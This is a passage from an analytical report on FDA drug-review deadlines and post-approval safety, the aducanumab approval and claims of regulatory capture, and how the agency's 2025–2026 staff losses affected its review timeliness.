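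Three economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, then disputed the 2012 results as well in *Time Enough for Safety*. Clark Nardinelli, of the FDA, had also criticized the 2008 paper. The three argued that the 2012 analysis used data with several clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables (factors that could produce the same pattern). They corrected the data, added the variables they thought necessary, and found that the link between time constraints and later safety events was neither robust nor statistically significant.

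A separate team's work is useful here because both sides had a position to defend. Nicholas Downing of Brigham and Women's Hospital and colleagues examined 222 new drugs and biologics approved from 2001 through 2010, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reported that 32 percent had a safety event after approval, and that near-deadline approval was significantly associated with a higher rate of events.

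This supports Carpenter's general finding but provides little evidence about withdrawals, since the 123 events included only three withdrawals, along with 61 black-box warnings and 59 safety communications. A new warning can mean that reviewers missed something, or that the FDA was watching a drug closely and acted on what it learned.

The FDA's economists take the second view further. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* that priority drugs and drugs that already had a black-box warning at approval were more likely to have serious safety events later. Other easily quantified information from the review was generally not associated with such events. They suggested that reviewers might not have been able to prevent these problems because the evidence available at the time did not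 reveal them. This is plausible for very rare side effects, but a careful reviewer may find a danger by reading case histories or reanalyzing data, even when nothing easily quantified in the file predicts it.

### Difficult drugs and the limits of the comparison

A basic problem with the deadline studies is that nobody assigns drugs to early or late approval at random. Reviewers can finish quickly when a drug is plainly safe and effective, but a drug with worrying side effects takes longer to review and is more likely to be approved close to the deadline. That drug would also be more likely to cause safety problems later, however carefully reviewers examined it.

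An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the FDA approves 100 straightforward drugs, each with a 2 percent chance of a later safety problem, and 100 difficult ones, each with a 10 percent chance. It approves 80 of the straightforward drugs and 20 of the difficult ones early, and the rest near the deadline.

- Problems expected among the 100 early approvals: 80 × 2% + 20 × 10% = 3.6
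- Problems expected among the 100 near-deadline approvals: 20 × 2% + 80 × 10% = 8.4

The near-deadline drugs have more than twice the rate of problems even though no reviewer rushed. Statistical adjustment can remove this difference only if the researcher has measured what made the drugs difficult to review. Disease, novelty and priority status capture some of that difficulty, but a database of approvals would not record an ambiguous sign of liver damage that a reviewer would notice in a trial.

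Carpenter and colleagues had two partial answers. Their comparison group included drugs approved both long before the deadline and after it, and the late ones were presumably not all easy. They also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same point in review before 1992, when the FDA had no deadlines. If drugs that take about a year to review are simply riskier, they should have been riskier then too, but the near-deadline drugs still did worse. This is a better test of rushing, though it brings back the differences between eras that complicate the withdrawal counts.

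The studies also follow only drugs that the FDA approved. A reviewer who runs out of time can meet the deadline by sending a letter that withholds approval. The GAO found that the FDA approved 54 percent of standard applications in the first round in 1998 but 37 percent in 2001, and that an inconclusive letter late in the cycle could satisfy a deadline. Deadline pressure therefore sometimes delays a drug instead of leading to an unsafe approval, but these studies can't show how often. If reviewers withhold approval from the most doubtful drugs when time runs out, the drugs they do approve may be safer than they would otherwise be.

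### Faster reviews and reported side effects

Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, studied the length of the whole review, which required no cutoff between near-deadline and other drugs. Olson counted the serious adverse reactions reported in each drug's first two years on the market. Such reports are far more common than withdrawals. The 310 drugs in the study, approved between 1990 and 2001, had 96,751 of them, including 17,797 that involved a death.

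AHRQ, the federal health research agency, partly funded the work and summarized it in *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. A review 10 months shorter was associated with 12 percent more serious reactions, 11 percent more hospitalizations and 11 percent more deaths. Average review times for these drugs fell by more than 14 months over the period.

There are enough reports to study rare events, but the reports have other problems. Each one is only a suspicion that a drug caused harm, and doctors never report many of the reactions they see. Popular drugs also get more reports because more people take them. Olson controlled for how widely each drug was used, the age, sex and medical conditions of its patients, its novelty, and whether it was already on sale abroad. But the FDA tends to speed up its review of the drugs that patients need most urgently, and very sick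 patients have more bad outcomes on any drug.

If Europeans have taken a drug for two years before its American launch, its worst side effects may already be known. When faster review makes the United States the first market, American patients face the risk of undiscovered side effects instead. Grabowski (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, therefore analyzed the delay before a drug's American launch as a separate factor, alongside review time and novelty.

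Even if faster review causes more adverse reactions, it may still be worthwhile, because patients also suffer while they wait for a good drug. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, proposed a general method for weighing the value of getting each drug sooner against the additional harm from drugs that turn out to be dangerous, and applied it to the user fee laws.

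Olson's figures give a rough estimate for an average drug. The 310 drugs averaged about 57 reported deaths in their first two years, so an 11 percent increase is about 6 more deaths. If the association is causal, a drug approved 10 months sooner must prevent more than 6 deaths in those 10 months for the earlier approval to save lives overall. If doctors report only a tenth of the deaths that drugs cause, it must prevent more than 60. An effective new cancer drug could easily do that. The tenth drug for high blood pressure probably could not, because patients already have similar treatments.

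Whether faster review does more good than harm therefore depends heavily on the drug, which supports the FDA's practice of setting a shorter deadline for priority drugs. Even if faster review is beneficial on average, hurrying the less important drugs could still cause needless harm.

### The December surge

Regulators also rush when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, using data from as far back as 1980. They found that regulators issued 18.6 percent of approvals in December, more than twice the average for the other months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

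Cohen and colleagues think this happens because officials want to finish pending work before a natural break. Official targets don't explain it, because the FDA's fiscal year ends in September and its review deadlines fall throughout the year.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. The comparison adjusted for disease and year, and in the American data the result held after a further adjustment for the size of each drug's market. The American estimate is less certain than the European one, and with the stricter controls it just misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

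This design accounts for difficult drugs better than the deadline studies do, because a difficult drug takes longer to review but has no obvious reason to be ready for approval in December rather than October. December drugs were no more novel than others and had not spent longer under review, which suggests that officials were not saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. To test whether companies timed risky applications to get a hurried December decision, the researchers worked out when each American drug would have been approved if the FDA had acted exactly on time. Drugs actually approved in December had more adverse effects than others, but drugs due in December did not.

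There is also some evidence that workload matters. In years when regulators left a larger share of approvals until December, each drug approved that month had more reported adverse effects. In the American data, an increase of 9 percentage points in December's share was associated with a 10 percent rise in reports. But this share is an indirect measure of workload, because it leaves out the files that officials rejected or had not yet reached.

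A rushed official could reject a drug as easily as approve it, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that approval is more attractive because the public can count approvals immediately, while their harms take years to appear. A rejection brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients, and nobody can identify the people it saved.

The researchers' estimate of the harm is much weaker than their evidence of a surge. They multiplied 77 December approvals a year in the United States and the EU by about 1,200 adverse effects per drug, then by the 20 percent excess, to get about 18,500 additional reports. Deaths make up 7.6 percent of American reports, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year, or as many as 9,000 under other assumptions. The calculation treats every additional report of a death as a death that more careful review would have prevented. It also leaves out the patients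 whom the approved drugs helped.

They propose that a regulator either limit approvals in any month to twice the average of the previous 11 months or hold drugs approved in a year-end rush for a second look in January. The second idea seems better, since a monthly limit could delay an urgent drug merely because other files were ready at the same time.

### Fees, deadlines or too few reviewers

Critics of the user fee program often combine three claims: that drugs are less safe because of industry money, because of review deadlines, and because the agency has too few reviewers to meet those deadlines properly. Replacing fees with taxes would address only the first claim. If deadlines are the problem, the FDA could extend them and still collect fees. If the problem is staffing, it could keep the fees and deadlines and hire more people.

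There is little evidence that user fees themselves make drugs less safe. Olson found little association between the fees and adverse reactions after accounting for the speed of review. This fits the earlier finding by Carpenter and colleagues that review speed depended more on staff numbers than on the source of funding. Neither result is decisive, because no comparable group of drugs went through a fast review funded entirely by taxpayers.

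Fees may also have affected safety by determining what work the FDA could afford. According to the National Academies, the drug center used its added staff mostly to shorten reviews and improve related processes. Meanwhile, staffing for the FDA's other programs fell from 7,736 in 1992 to 6,571 in 2000, and the agency inspected medical device manufacturers less often. Any harm from those cuts would fall on people who use other products, so studies of new drugs would not detect it. The 2002 renewal, which first let fees pay for monitoring drugs after approval, set aside about $71 million over five years and 100 new positions for that work.

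The claim that deadlines make approved drugs less safe has better support. Deadlines clearly change when the FDA approves drugs. Two separate teams found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, and the December results make it more believable that hurry causes some of the harm. But the FDA's economists could not reproduce Carpenter's result with data they considered clean, and difficult drugs may account for part of the difference. Deadlines probably do some harm, mostly through inadequate labels and missed warnings, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

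The claim about too few reviewers is the most plausible and the least tested. The GAO documented the strain on staff after the 1997 renewal, which shortened the deadlines and required the FDA to meet companies while their drugs were still in trials. A typical meeting involved 17 reviewers, and a comprehensive one took 125 to 545 staff hours, mostly for preparation. The upper figure is about a quarter of one person's working year. The FDA scheduled 1,361 meetings in fiscal 2001.

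The FDA was also losing reviewers. From 1998 to 2000 it lost an average of 14.1 percent of its mathematical statisticians each year, compared with 3.7 percent at the National Institutes of Health and 7.3 percent across the government. Of the six scientific occupations the auditors compared, only chemists left the FDA at a lower rate than they left the government as a whole.

Reviewers who stayed had less time for training. The FDA recommended about 20 days of training and professional development a year, including time spent mentoring new colleagues. Reviewers in the drug center averaged 19 days in 2000 and 2001, but those in the biologics center averaged 12, and officials said reviewers were skipping training to meet the deadlines. In a 2000 survey, 27 percent of companies said a lack of expertise at the FDA was holding up approvals, compared with 17 percent in 1995.

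This evidence does not show that drugs approved by overworked or inexperienced reviewers were more dangerous. The GAO did not connect workload or training to the safety of particular drugs. Carpenter and colleagues included the drug center's staffing in their analysis of when the FDA approved drugs, but not in their main analysis of what happened to those drugs afterward. A direct test would compare the drugs each reviewer approved while handling five files with those the same reviewer approved while handling two, to see whether the first group had more safety problems.

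## The approval of aducanumab and the case for capture

A shortage of reviewers cannot explain every questionable approval. In June 2021, senior FDA officials approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab even though the agency's statisticians, who had been studying the data for two years, thought the evidence too weak. Critics call this regulatory capture. Congress later obtained many of the internal documents, so outsiders can test the charge in unusual detail.

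Aducanumab, which the biotechnology company Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes plaques of the protein beta-amyloid from the brain. The plaques are a hallmark of Alzheimer's, but when Biogen began its large trials in 2015, nobody had shown that removing them helps patients.

### Two identical trials, opposite results

Biogen ran two trials with the same design, Study 301 and Study 302. Each compared a low dose, a high dose and a placebo in people with early Alzheimer's, and measured their decline on an 18-point scale. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials for futility, after an independent committee looked at the results for about half the patients and concluded that the trials were unlikely to succeed.

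More results had come in while the committee was working, and they changed the findings of one trial. In Study 302, patients on the high dose declined by 0.39 points less than patients on placebo, a small but statistically significant difference. In Study 301, high-dose patients did slightly worse than those on placebo. The FDA normally requires two good trials, or one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, so Biogen would have to run another trial unless it could explain why Study 301 had failed.

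Biogen's explanation was that patients in Study 301 had received too little of the drug. People with a gene variant called APOE ε4 were more prone to aducanumab's main side effect, abnormalities on brain scans, so Biogen at first gave them a lower dose. It later raised their dose, but Study 301 was further along by then, so fewer of its patients with the variant got a long course at the full dose. The FDA's neurology reviewers found this persuasive. They also pointed to four patients in Study 301 who had declined unusually fast.

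The FDA's statisticians did not accept the explanation. In *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), the House committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce released minutes that record the statisticians' objections. Among Study 302 patients who enrolled after the dose change, the low dose seemed to work better than the high one. Patients without the variant had been eligible for the high dose from the start, yet they generally benefited less than those with it. Leaving out three of the four fast decliners did not make Study 301's results positive. Within Study 302, the patients who lost the most plaque did not noticeably do better than the others.

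The underlying disagreement was about method. The statisticians gave little weight to analyses that nobody had planned in advance, because researchers who look for a reason why a trial failed can usually find one. The neurologists thought that when two identical trials gave opposite results, researchers should look for the reason.

### A year of joint work

In May 2019 Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the new findings at a conference in Philadelphia with Billy Dunn, who led neurology drug review at the FDA. Dunn suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting, on June 14, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyze the data together. The FDA listed five possible conclusions, ranging from full approval to a finding that the drug did not work.

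Over the next year, FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, according to the same House committees' staff report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022). More than 40 were meetings of the joint working group.

Four FDA statisticians were on the attendance list for the group's first meeting. In September 2019 one of them told an internal gathering of statisticians that the evidence fell short of the legal standard, but the neurology team was not there. Around October the group turned to explaining Study 301. The statistical reviewer later said that the neurology division had told the statisticians it no longer needed them, and the division stopped inviting them to the working meetings. They still attended the formal ones. In October the FDA also told Biogen that the evidence pointed toward full approval, nine months before Biogen finished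 submitting its application.

The application was complete on July 7, 2020. The FDA gave it priority review and aimed to decide by December. The statisticians recalled that Dunn told them to focus on Study 302 and said they did not have to review Study 301, but they reviewed both.

### The committee's vote and the change of route

The FDA took the application to an advisory committee of outside experts on November 6, 2020. Normally the agency and the company each write a briefing document for such a meeting. This time they wrote one together, which the FDA had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen could read the FDA's draft responses to its arguments, and in October the agency asked Biogen to move a paragraph by FDA staff into the company's part of the document. The statisticians first saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due. Their review became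 an appendix that started on page 246.

Oakes (2020) reported in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* that some committee members found it hard to tell the FDA's view from Biogen's. The committee still voted heavily against the drug, and the HHS Office of Inspector General gives the vote counts in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025).

| Question put to the 11 members | Yes | No | Uncertain |
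|---|---|---|---|
| Is Study 302 by itself strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a small early trial, Study 103, support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects amyloid plaques? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the data, can Study 302 serve as the primary evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

In March and April 2021 an internal council of senior FDA officials also discussed the drug. Most members thought the evidence too weak for standard approval and wanted a third trial. One warned that a mistaken approval could lead millions of people to take a drug that was useless or harmful. A senior leader suggested accelerated approval instead. Under this procedure the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a "surrogate endpoint", a marker reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a trial to confirm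 the benefit. The council did not take up the suggestion.

Nineteen days after the council's last meeting, the heads of the FDA's drug, biologics and cancer centers backed accelerated approval because aducanumab removes plaque. The director of the Office of Biostatistics dissented, arguing that the evidence did not support any kind of approval. The FDA approved the drug on June 7. Dunn had told the advisory committee in November that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate, and the FDA did not consult the committee again before approving the drug on that basis. Three committee members resigned in protest.

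In its 2018 guidance on Alzheimer's drugs, the FDA had found no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on amyloid would predict a benefit. The agency told Congress that it had relied on newer data from aducanumab and two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab. A later trial confirmed that lecanemab helps patients, and the FDA gave traditional approval to lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. This makes plaque removal a more believable marker of benefit than it was in 2021, but it does not settle whether aducanumab works.

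Biogen never finished the confirmatory trial meant to verify aducanumab's clinical benefit. The drug earned the company only $3 million in 2021 at an initial price of $56,000 per patient per year, and in April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial (Biogen, 2024). It attributed the decision to other priorities in its Alzheimer's research, not to safety or efficacy, and said it had looked for partners or outside funding without success.

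### How the inside story came out

Parts of the story were always public. Biogen had described the collaboration in press releases and presentations, and the FDA published the joint briefing document, including the statistician's appendix. A month after the committee met, the consumer group Public Citizen (2020) had enough information to complain that the collaboration had "dangerously compromised" the reviewers' independence. The FDA opened an internal review in response. After the approval, it posted its own reviews of the drug and the minutes of its formal meetings with Biogen.

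The FDA finished its internal review on May 30, 2021, eight days before the approval, but did not publish it. The House committees released the review and the council's minutes in December 2022, after an 18-month investigation that covered more than 500,000 pages. Most of what outsiders know about how the statisticians stopped being part of the joint work comes from that review.

Even Congress could not fully reconstruct the FDA's contacts with Biogen. Biogen, not the FDA, kept the notes of the working meetings. The House committees found at least 66 calls and email exchanges with no official record beyond the messages that scheduled them. The FDA's administrative file, which is supposed to document the basis for a decision, recorded only five meetings with Biogen in the year when the committees counted more than 40. Confidentiality does more damage when the agency keeps poor records, because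 a later investigator has to rely on the company's records.

### Industry money and negotiated goals

An agency can come to favor the industry it regulates for several reasons. It may depend on the industry's money or work to performance goals that the industry helped write. Its staff may hope for jobs at the companies they review, or may come to think as those companies do after years of working with them.

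Dependence on fees is the most familiar explanation, but it fits aducanumab worst. Approving the drug would not have increased the FDA's total fee revenue, and no single company pays a large share of the fees. At 2025 rates, a company with three full-fee applications and 50 approved products would have owed about $33 million, or a little over 2 percent of the year's fee revenue target.

The FDA depends on fees from companies as a group. If that dependence makes reviewers lenient, it should make them somewhat lenient toward every company. It would not explain why one company got a year of joint analysis that FDA reviewers called atypical.

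The negotiated goals mattered a little more. The internal review defended the FDA's contact with Biogen by describing timely communication with companies as a core activity of the agency and citing the PDUFA VI commitment letter. The FDA therefore judged its own conduct partly by a document that industry had helped to write. But the review also found that the collaboration had exceeded the norm in some respects, so the letter cannot explain all of it.

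The most harmful deadline was one the FDA set for itself. A priority review would have run until about March 2021, but the agency aimed to decide by December 2020. Under FDA policy, staff are supposed to take unresolved scientific disputes up the management chain. Reviewers on both sides said it would have been very difficult to postpone the advisory committee meeting to settle this one and still decide by December. By hurrying, the FDA lost the chance to resolve the dispute before the meeting, and it still did not decide until June 2021.

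### Jobs after the FDA

In a 2016 research letter in the *BMJ*, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad of Oregon Health & Science University used LinkedIn, publication records and other public sources to trace the careers of 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood disease drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies (KFF Health News, *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*). The researchers could not determine what the other 11 did (Time, *Is the FDA Too Cozy With Drug Companies?*). The share of all 55 who moved to industry is therefore between 27 and 47 percent.

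Outside advisers have a similar incentive. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a count in which 66 of 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on drug approvals received payments from drug companies. Critics call this a "pay-later" conflict of interest.

Prasad told Time that he did not suspect overt collusion but worried that a reviewer who hopes for a job in industry may be less willing to object. The study found no impropriety, and the FDA answered that it had numerous policies against conflicts of interest, according to The Scientist's *Q&A*. *The Political Sociology of NICE*, a study of Britain's drug cost-effectiveness body, treats the revolving door as a sign of possible capture but not proof that any individual behaved improperly.

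Reviewers' moves to industry reveal little on their own about how they made decisions. Companies want former reviewers partly because these reviewers know what a sound application looks like, and a reviewer might impress a future employer more by being rigorous than agreeable. The statisticians who objected in the aducanumab case could presumably have found work in industry too. A useful study would check whether reviewers who later joined industry had been easier on companies than colleagues who stayed, but Bien and Prasad's data don't allow that comparison.

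### A shared outlook

The documents best support constant contact as the explanation. The minutes of the first working meeting describe an "aligned mission" to move ahead as fast as possible. They include a statement that the team, made up of both FDA and Biogen staff, should feel proud of driving the work forward, and a reminder to maintain scientific rigor. By the following year, FDA staff were helping to draft the company's case to the advisory committee. They also suggested that the label cover everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. Some of Biogen's own Alzheimer's staff worried that such a broad label would damage the company's credibility. Biogen accepted it anyway, and the FDA narrowed it at Biogen's request a month after approval.

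The label is hard to explain as Biogen getting what it wanted, because the FDA offered more than some of the company's staff thought the evidence supported. It looks more like the work of officials who had come to believe in the drug. Dunn was already enthusiastic around the time of the June 2019 meeting, when, according to the internal review, he thought Study 302 might be "a home run". His conviction may therefore have led to the close collaboration as much as the collaboration strengthened it.

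The FDA told Fortune (2022) that frequent contact is part of its job because it needs adequate information to make decisions. The internal review found no evidence that the contacts before Biogen applied were inappropriate, given the public health stakes. That finding deserves some weight, but the FDA's Office of Medical Policy carried out the review, and its director had supported accelerated approval a month earlier. The review also criticized the joint briefing document, which makes its findings more credible.

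Patients also wanted the drug. Millions of Americans have Alzheimer's, no existing treatment slowed the underlying disease, and the two senior officials who wrote memos supporting approval cited this need. The FDA's earlier approval of eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease in children, shows how strong pressure from patients can be. The advisory committee voted 8 to 6 against eteplirsen. Most of the six who favored it cited patients' testimony, and three of the six were patient or consumer representatives. The review team thought the drug's effect on a marker protein was too small to predict a benefit, but the head of the drug center overruled them in 2016.

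Patient pressure and industry influence partly overlap. According to studies cited in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, 68 percent of patient advocacy organizations receive donations from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and 12 percent get more than half their money from industry. But people with a fatal disease have their own reasons to accept a risky drug. AIDS activists demanded faster approvals in the 1980s, when taxes still paid for the FDA's reviews, so ending user fees would not end this kind of pressure.

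The head of the drug center also argued that without approval, the company would lack the money to keep researching eteplirsen and similar drugs. This reason bears more directly on capture, because a regulator that considers a company's finances in this way has taken on part of the company's problem, even if the motive is to help patients. The FDA cited the eteplirsen decision when it approved three similar drugs between 2019 and 2021. A reviewer of one of them saw no clear evidence that the drug met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals.

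### Reviewers who could object but not decide

The HHS Office of Inspector General looked for similar problems in 24 accelerated approvals, including aducanumab. It chose ten because people it interviewed had named them as concerning and drew the other 14 at random from the remaining 268. Apart from aducanumab, only two raised similar concerns: eteplirsen and a drug meant to prevent premature birth, whose approval the FDA withdrew in 2023 after the confirmatory trial failed. Because the sample favored suspect drugs, the rate among all accelerated approvals is probably lower than 3 in 24. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) concluded that the inspector general had found neither malfeasance nor a systemic problem. However, the office did not judge whether the FDA's decisions were right.

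Aducanumab is therefore better evidence of capture in one part of the FDA than in the whole agency. The neurology leadership worked so closely with the drug's maker that it lost some of its independence, while statisticians and most of the internal council opposed approval. Even the narrower claim is uncertain, because officials who sincerely believed in the drug and wanted to help desperate patients might have acted much the same way if the company had worked less closely with them.

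Congress responded in late 2022 by letting the FDA require that confirmatory trials be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and by creating a council to keep such approvals consistent. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the FDA define when this council must advise on an application. The FDA refused, and the office recorded the recommendation as unimplemented when it closed the matter in May 2026. The FDA carried out a second recommendation, to keep better records of its meetings with companies.

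More reviewers would not have changed the decision on aducanumab. The FDA had skilled statisticians who saw the data, identified the weaknesses and said so repeatedly, and their director took the objection to the head of the drug center. But the neurology office, which had been working with Biogen for two years, had the power to sign the approval. It reported to the director of the Office of New Drugs, who learned of the dispute only around the time the advisory committee's papers were due.

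## The FDA's staff losses of 2025 and 2026

The FDA had enough skilled reviewers to find the weaknesses in the case for aducanumab, but in 2025 it began to lose such people. Its drug and biologics centers shrank by about a fifth during the year, while the deadlines for reviewing applications stayed the same. The period is therefore a natural experiment in what happens when reviewer capacity falls, although the effect of the staff losses is hard to isolate. The agency also changed leaders repeatedly, paused some work during a long government shutdown, and faced claims of political interference in its reviews, any of which could delay a decision or make it worse.

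### Who left

In April 2025 the FDA's parent department, HHS, began cutting about 10,000 jobs, including around 3,500 at the FDA, according to *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* (Eglovitch, 2025). Other employees resigned or retired early. This table adds together the figures for the drug and biologics centers from the FDA's *CDER & CBER Net Hiring Data*.

| Quarter | Joined | Left | Staff at end of quarter |
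|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 174 | 113 | 7,478 |
| January–March 2025 | 37 | 160 | 7,355 |
| April–June 2025 | 6 | 331 | 7,030 |
| July–September 2025 | 10 | 940 | 6,100 |
| October–December 2025 | 55 | 145 | 6,010 |

The centers lost much of this capacity earlier than the table suggests. Steven Grossman, a consultant who writes about the FDA, told Eglovitch that the summer departures included people who had retired, lost their jobs or gone on leave earlier in the year. He calculated that the remaining staff would have to become 20 percent more productive to do the previous year's work, a gain that would take several years if it was possible at all.

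The workload was also growing. The FDA counted 157 original applications in fiscal 2025, up from 129 the year before. Requests for manufacturing changes that need its prior approval were a third above their five-year average.

HHS had announced that it would spare reviewers and inspectors, and the layoffs fell mainly on policy, communications and administrative staff. But reviewers depend on those staff. Project managers keep reviews on schedule, and policy staff write the guidance on what evidence companies should submit.

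The FDA's performance report roughly shows which offices shrank, because it converts the hours each one spent on user-fee work into full-time staff. Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, the Office of New Drugs, which includes the physicians who lead reviews, shrank by 2 percent. The drug center's executive programs office, which organizes advisory committees and staff training, shrank by 21 percent. The group that inspects drug factories shrank by 18 percent, although HHS had promised to protect inspectors.

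These figures probably understate the losses, since people who left in September had already worked most of the year. They also don't separate reviewers from other Office of New Drugs staff, such as project managers. Although the layoffs spared reviewers, some still left, and the agency acknowledged unusually high attrition and the loss of some review capacity.

Many of those who left were hard to replace. PharmaVoice reported that managers with decades of experience took early retirement. Such managers know how the agency handled similar drugs in the past and can help with unusual applications.

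The FDA's biologics and drug centers also changed directors. Peter Marks, who had led the biologics center since 2016, left under pressure in the spring of 2025. Vinay Prasad, who had studied reviewers' moves to industry, replaced him. The drug center got another new director in November, as Eglovitch (2025) noted in *This week at the FDA*. Richard Pazdur, the longtime head of the agency's cancer drug program, took the job but left within weeks.

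Makary resigned as commissioner in 2026, and Kyle Diamantas led the agency temporarily from May. The White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent job, Heidi Overton, in November. On November 30 HHS announced that Sara Brenner would become acting commissioner, a job she had held before. Some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

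### Fee money and the hiring freeze

A lack of fee revenue did not cause these staff losses. In fiscal 2025 the FDA collected $1.46 billion in drug user fees, spent $1.36 billion, and ended the year with a balance of $414 million. At the program's average cost of $236,465 per full-time employee, that balance would pay for about 1,750 people for a year, more than the two centers lost. The agency has to keep part of it in reserve, but the rest could have paid for many replacements.

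An executive order paused hiring, and the administration extended the pause in July 2025, so the FDA could not advertise jobs to outside candidates. The two centers took on 16 people between April and September. User fees had kept drug review funded when Congress was reluctant to pay for it, but they could not protect it from a president who wanted fewer federal employees.

The PDUFA VII commitment letter set a target of 44 new positions for fiscal 2025. The agency filled 17 of them, none after March, according to the FDA's *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates*. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, it filled none of the 15 positions targeted for that year.

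Over the first three years of PDUFA VII, the FDA filled 275 of 352 promised positions, or 78 percent. This count does not subtract people who leave, and it can include employees who move from one FDA job to another. The two centers had 6,718 employees when PDUFA VII began in October 2022 and 6,100 three years later, a decline that a target for total staff would at least have made visible.

The agency has since tried to rebuild. In November 2025 it told Fierce Biotech that it was filling 1,050 positions, though the government's job site listed no FDA vacancies at the time (*FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers*). In the first three months of 2026 the drug center kept hiring but lost more people than it hired (Pink Sheet, *US FDA's CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave*). More than 1,000 jobs were still open that November, and an attorney interviewed for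 *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) did not expect the shortage to end soon. Some employees also feared that a new HHS performance assessment would lead to more layoffs, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

### Goal dates met and missed

The FDA still made most of its decisions on time. It met all 10 of its review goals for applications submitted in fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2025, it was missing two goals when the year ended. It had acted on time on six of seven priority applications for drugs without new active ingredients, and on five of six resubmitted requests to approve new uses of existing drugs. The agency blamed staff losses but also pointed out that one late decision in so small a group is enough to miss a 90 percent goal.

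These results are weak evidence of how well the smaller workforce performs, because the agency had not yet decided 117 of the 157 original applications from fiscal 2025. Most of those decisions were due in fiscal 2026.

Zachary Brennan of Endpoints News looked at all 53 novel drugs and biologics approved in calendar 2025. The FDA met nearly all of its deadlines, according to *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, a summary by the consultancy The FDA Group. Only two reviews lasted more than 12 months after the agency accepted the application, and Brennan attributed both to extensions for new data. But the standard deadline is 10 months, so a decision could be almost two months late and still come within 12 months.

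The FDA's list marks four new products from the fiscal 2024 applications as late. The delays have different explanations, which I take partly from company announcements and press reports of the time.

The FDA took 12.3 months instead of 8 to review Symvess, a lab-grown blood vessel for injured patients. It approved the product in December 2024, so the staff losses of 2025 cannot explain the delay.

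The clearest case of a delay caused by a lack of staff is the FDA's review of Ekterly, a pill for attacks of swelling in people with a hereditary disorder. The review took 12.5 months instead of 12. Ekterly's maker, KalVista, announced that the FDA had cited a heavy workload and limited resources.

The FDA took 13.5 months instead of 12 to review Novavax's Covid-19 vaccine, Nuvaxovid. According to press reports, career staff were ready to approve it by the April 1, 2025 deadline, but senior officials intervened and asked for more data. The agency approved it in May, but only for older people and those at higher risk. If the reports are right, extra reviewers would not have prevented this delay.

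The FDA's handling of elamipretide, a drug for a rare and often fatal genetic disease called Barth syndrome, is harder to explain. The agency missed an extended deadline in late April 2025, weeks after the layoffs, and declined to approve the drug a month later. It then approved a new submission in 1.1 months. The loss of staff may have slowed the first decision, but the evidence was also difficult to judge. The main trial had only 12 patients and missed its goals, and an advisory committee had voted 10 to 6 in the drug's favor.

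The FDA met its 90 percent goals for fiscal 2024 despite these four cases. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets found a larger decline in timeliness when they grouped approvals by the date they were granted instead of the date companies applied. In the second half of 2025, 78 percent of approvals of new drugs and new uses came on time, compared with 85 to 90 percent historically. The FDA Group reports that RBC attributed the drop to short staffing. RBC's figure leaves out rejections, but it covers the months after most of the staff losses, which the agency's own figures mostly do not.

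Companies complained more about advice than about late decisions. Eight leaders of companies and institutions with drugs in trials told BioCentury (*FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight*, 2025) that departures were slowing contact with the agency and making its guidance worse, especially for small firms. Most of the article's sources asked for anonymity because they feared damaging their dealings with the FDA. According to the agency's figures, it scheduled 91 percent of end-of-phase meetings on time, up from 83 percent, but sent fewer of its written answers on time. It also began letting companies email follow-up questions after a meeting and promised to reply within three business days.

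Poor advice could do more damage than a late decision. A company that designs the wrong trial because of it may lose years, and reviewers will have weaker evidence when they assess its application.

### What timeliness leaves out

The FDA can meet a goal date whether or not its reviewers have read the application carefully. A statistician who reruns ten of the company's analyses gets the same credit as one who reruns two. If a team loses a member but its deadline stays the same, the remaining reviewers can still meet it by checking less, and the agency's performance figures will not change.

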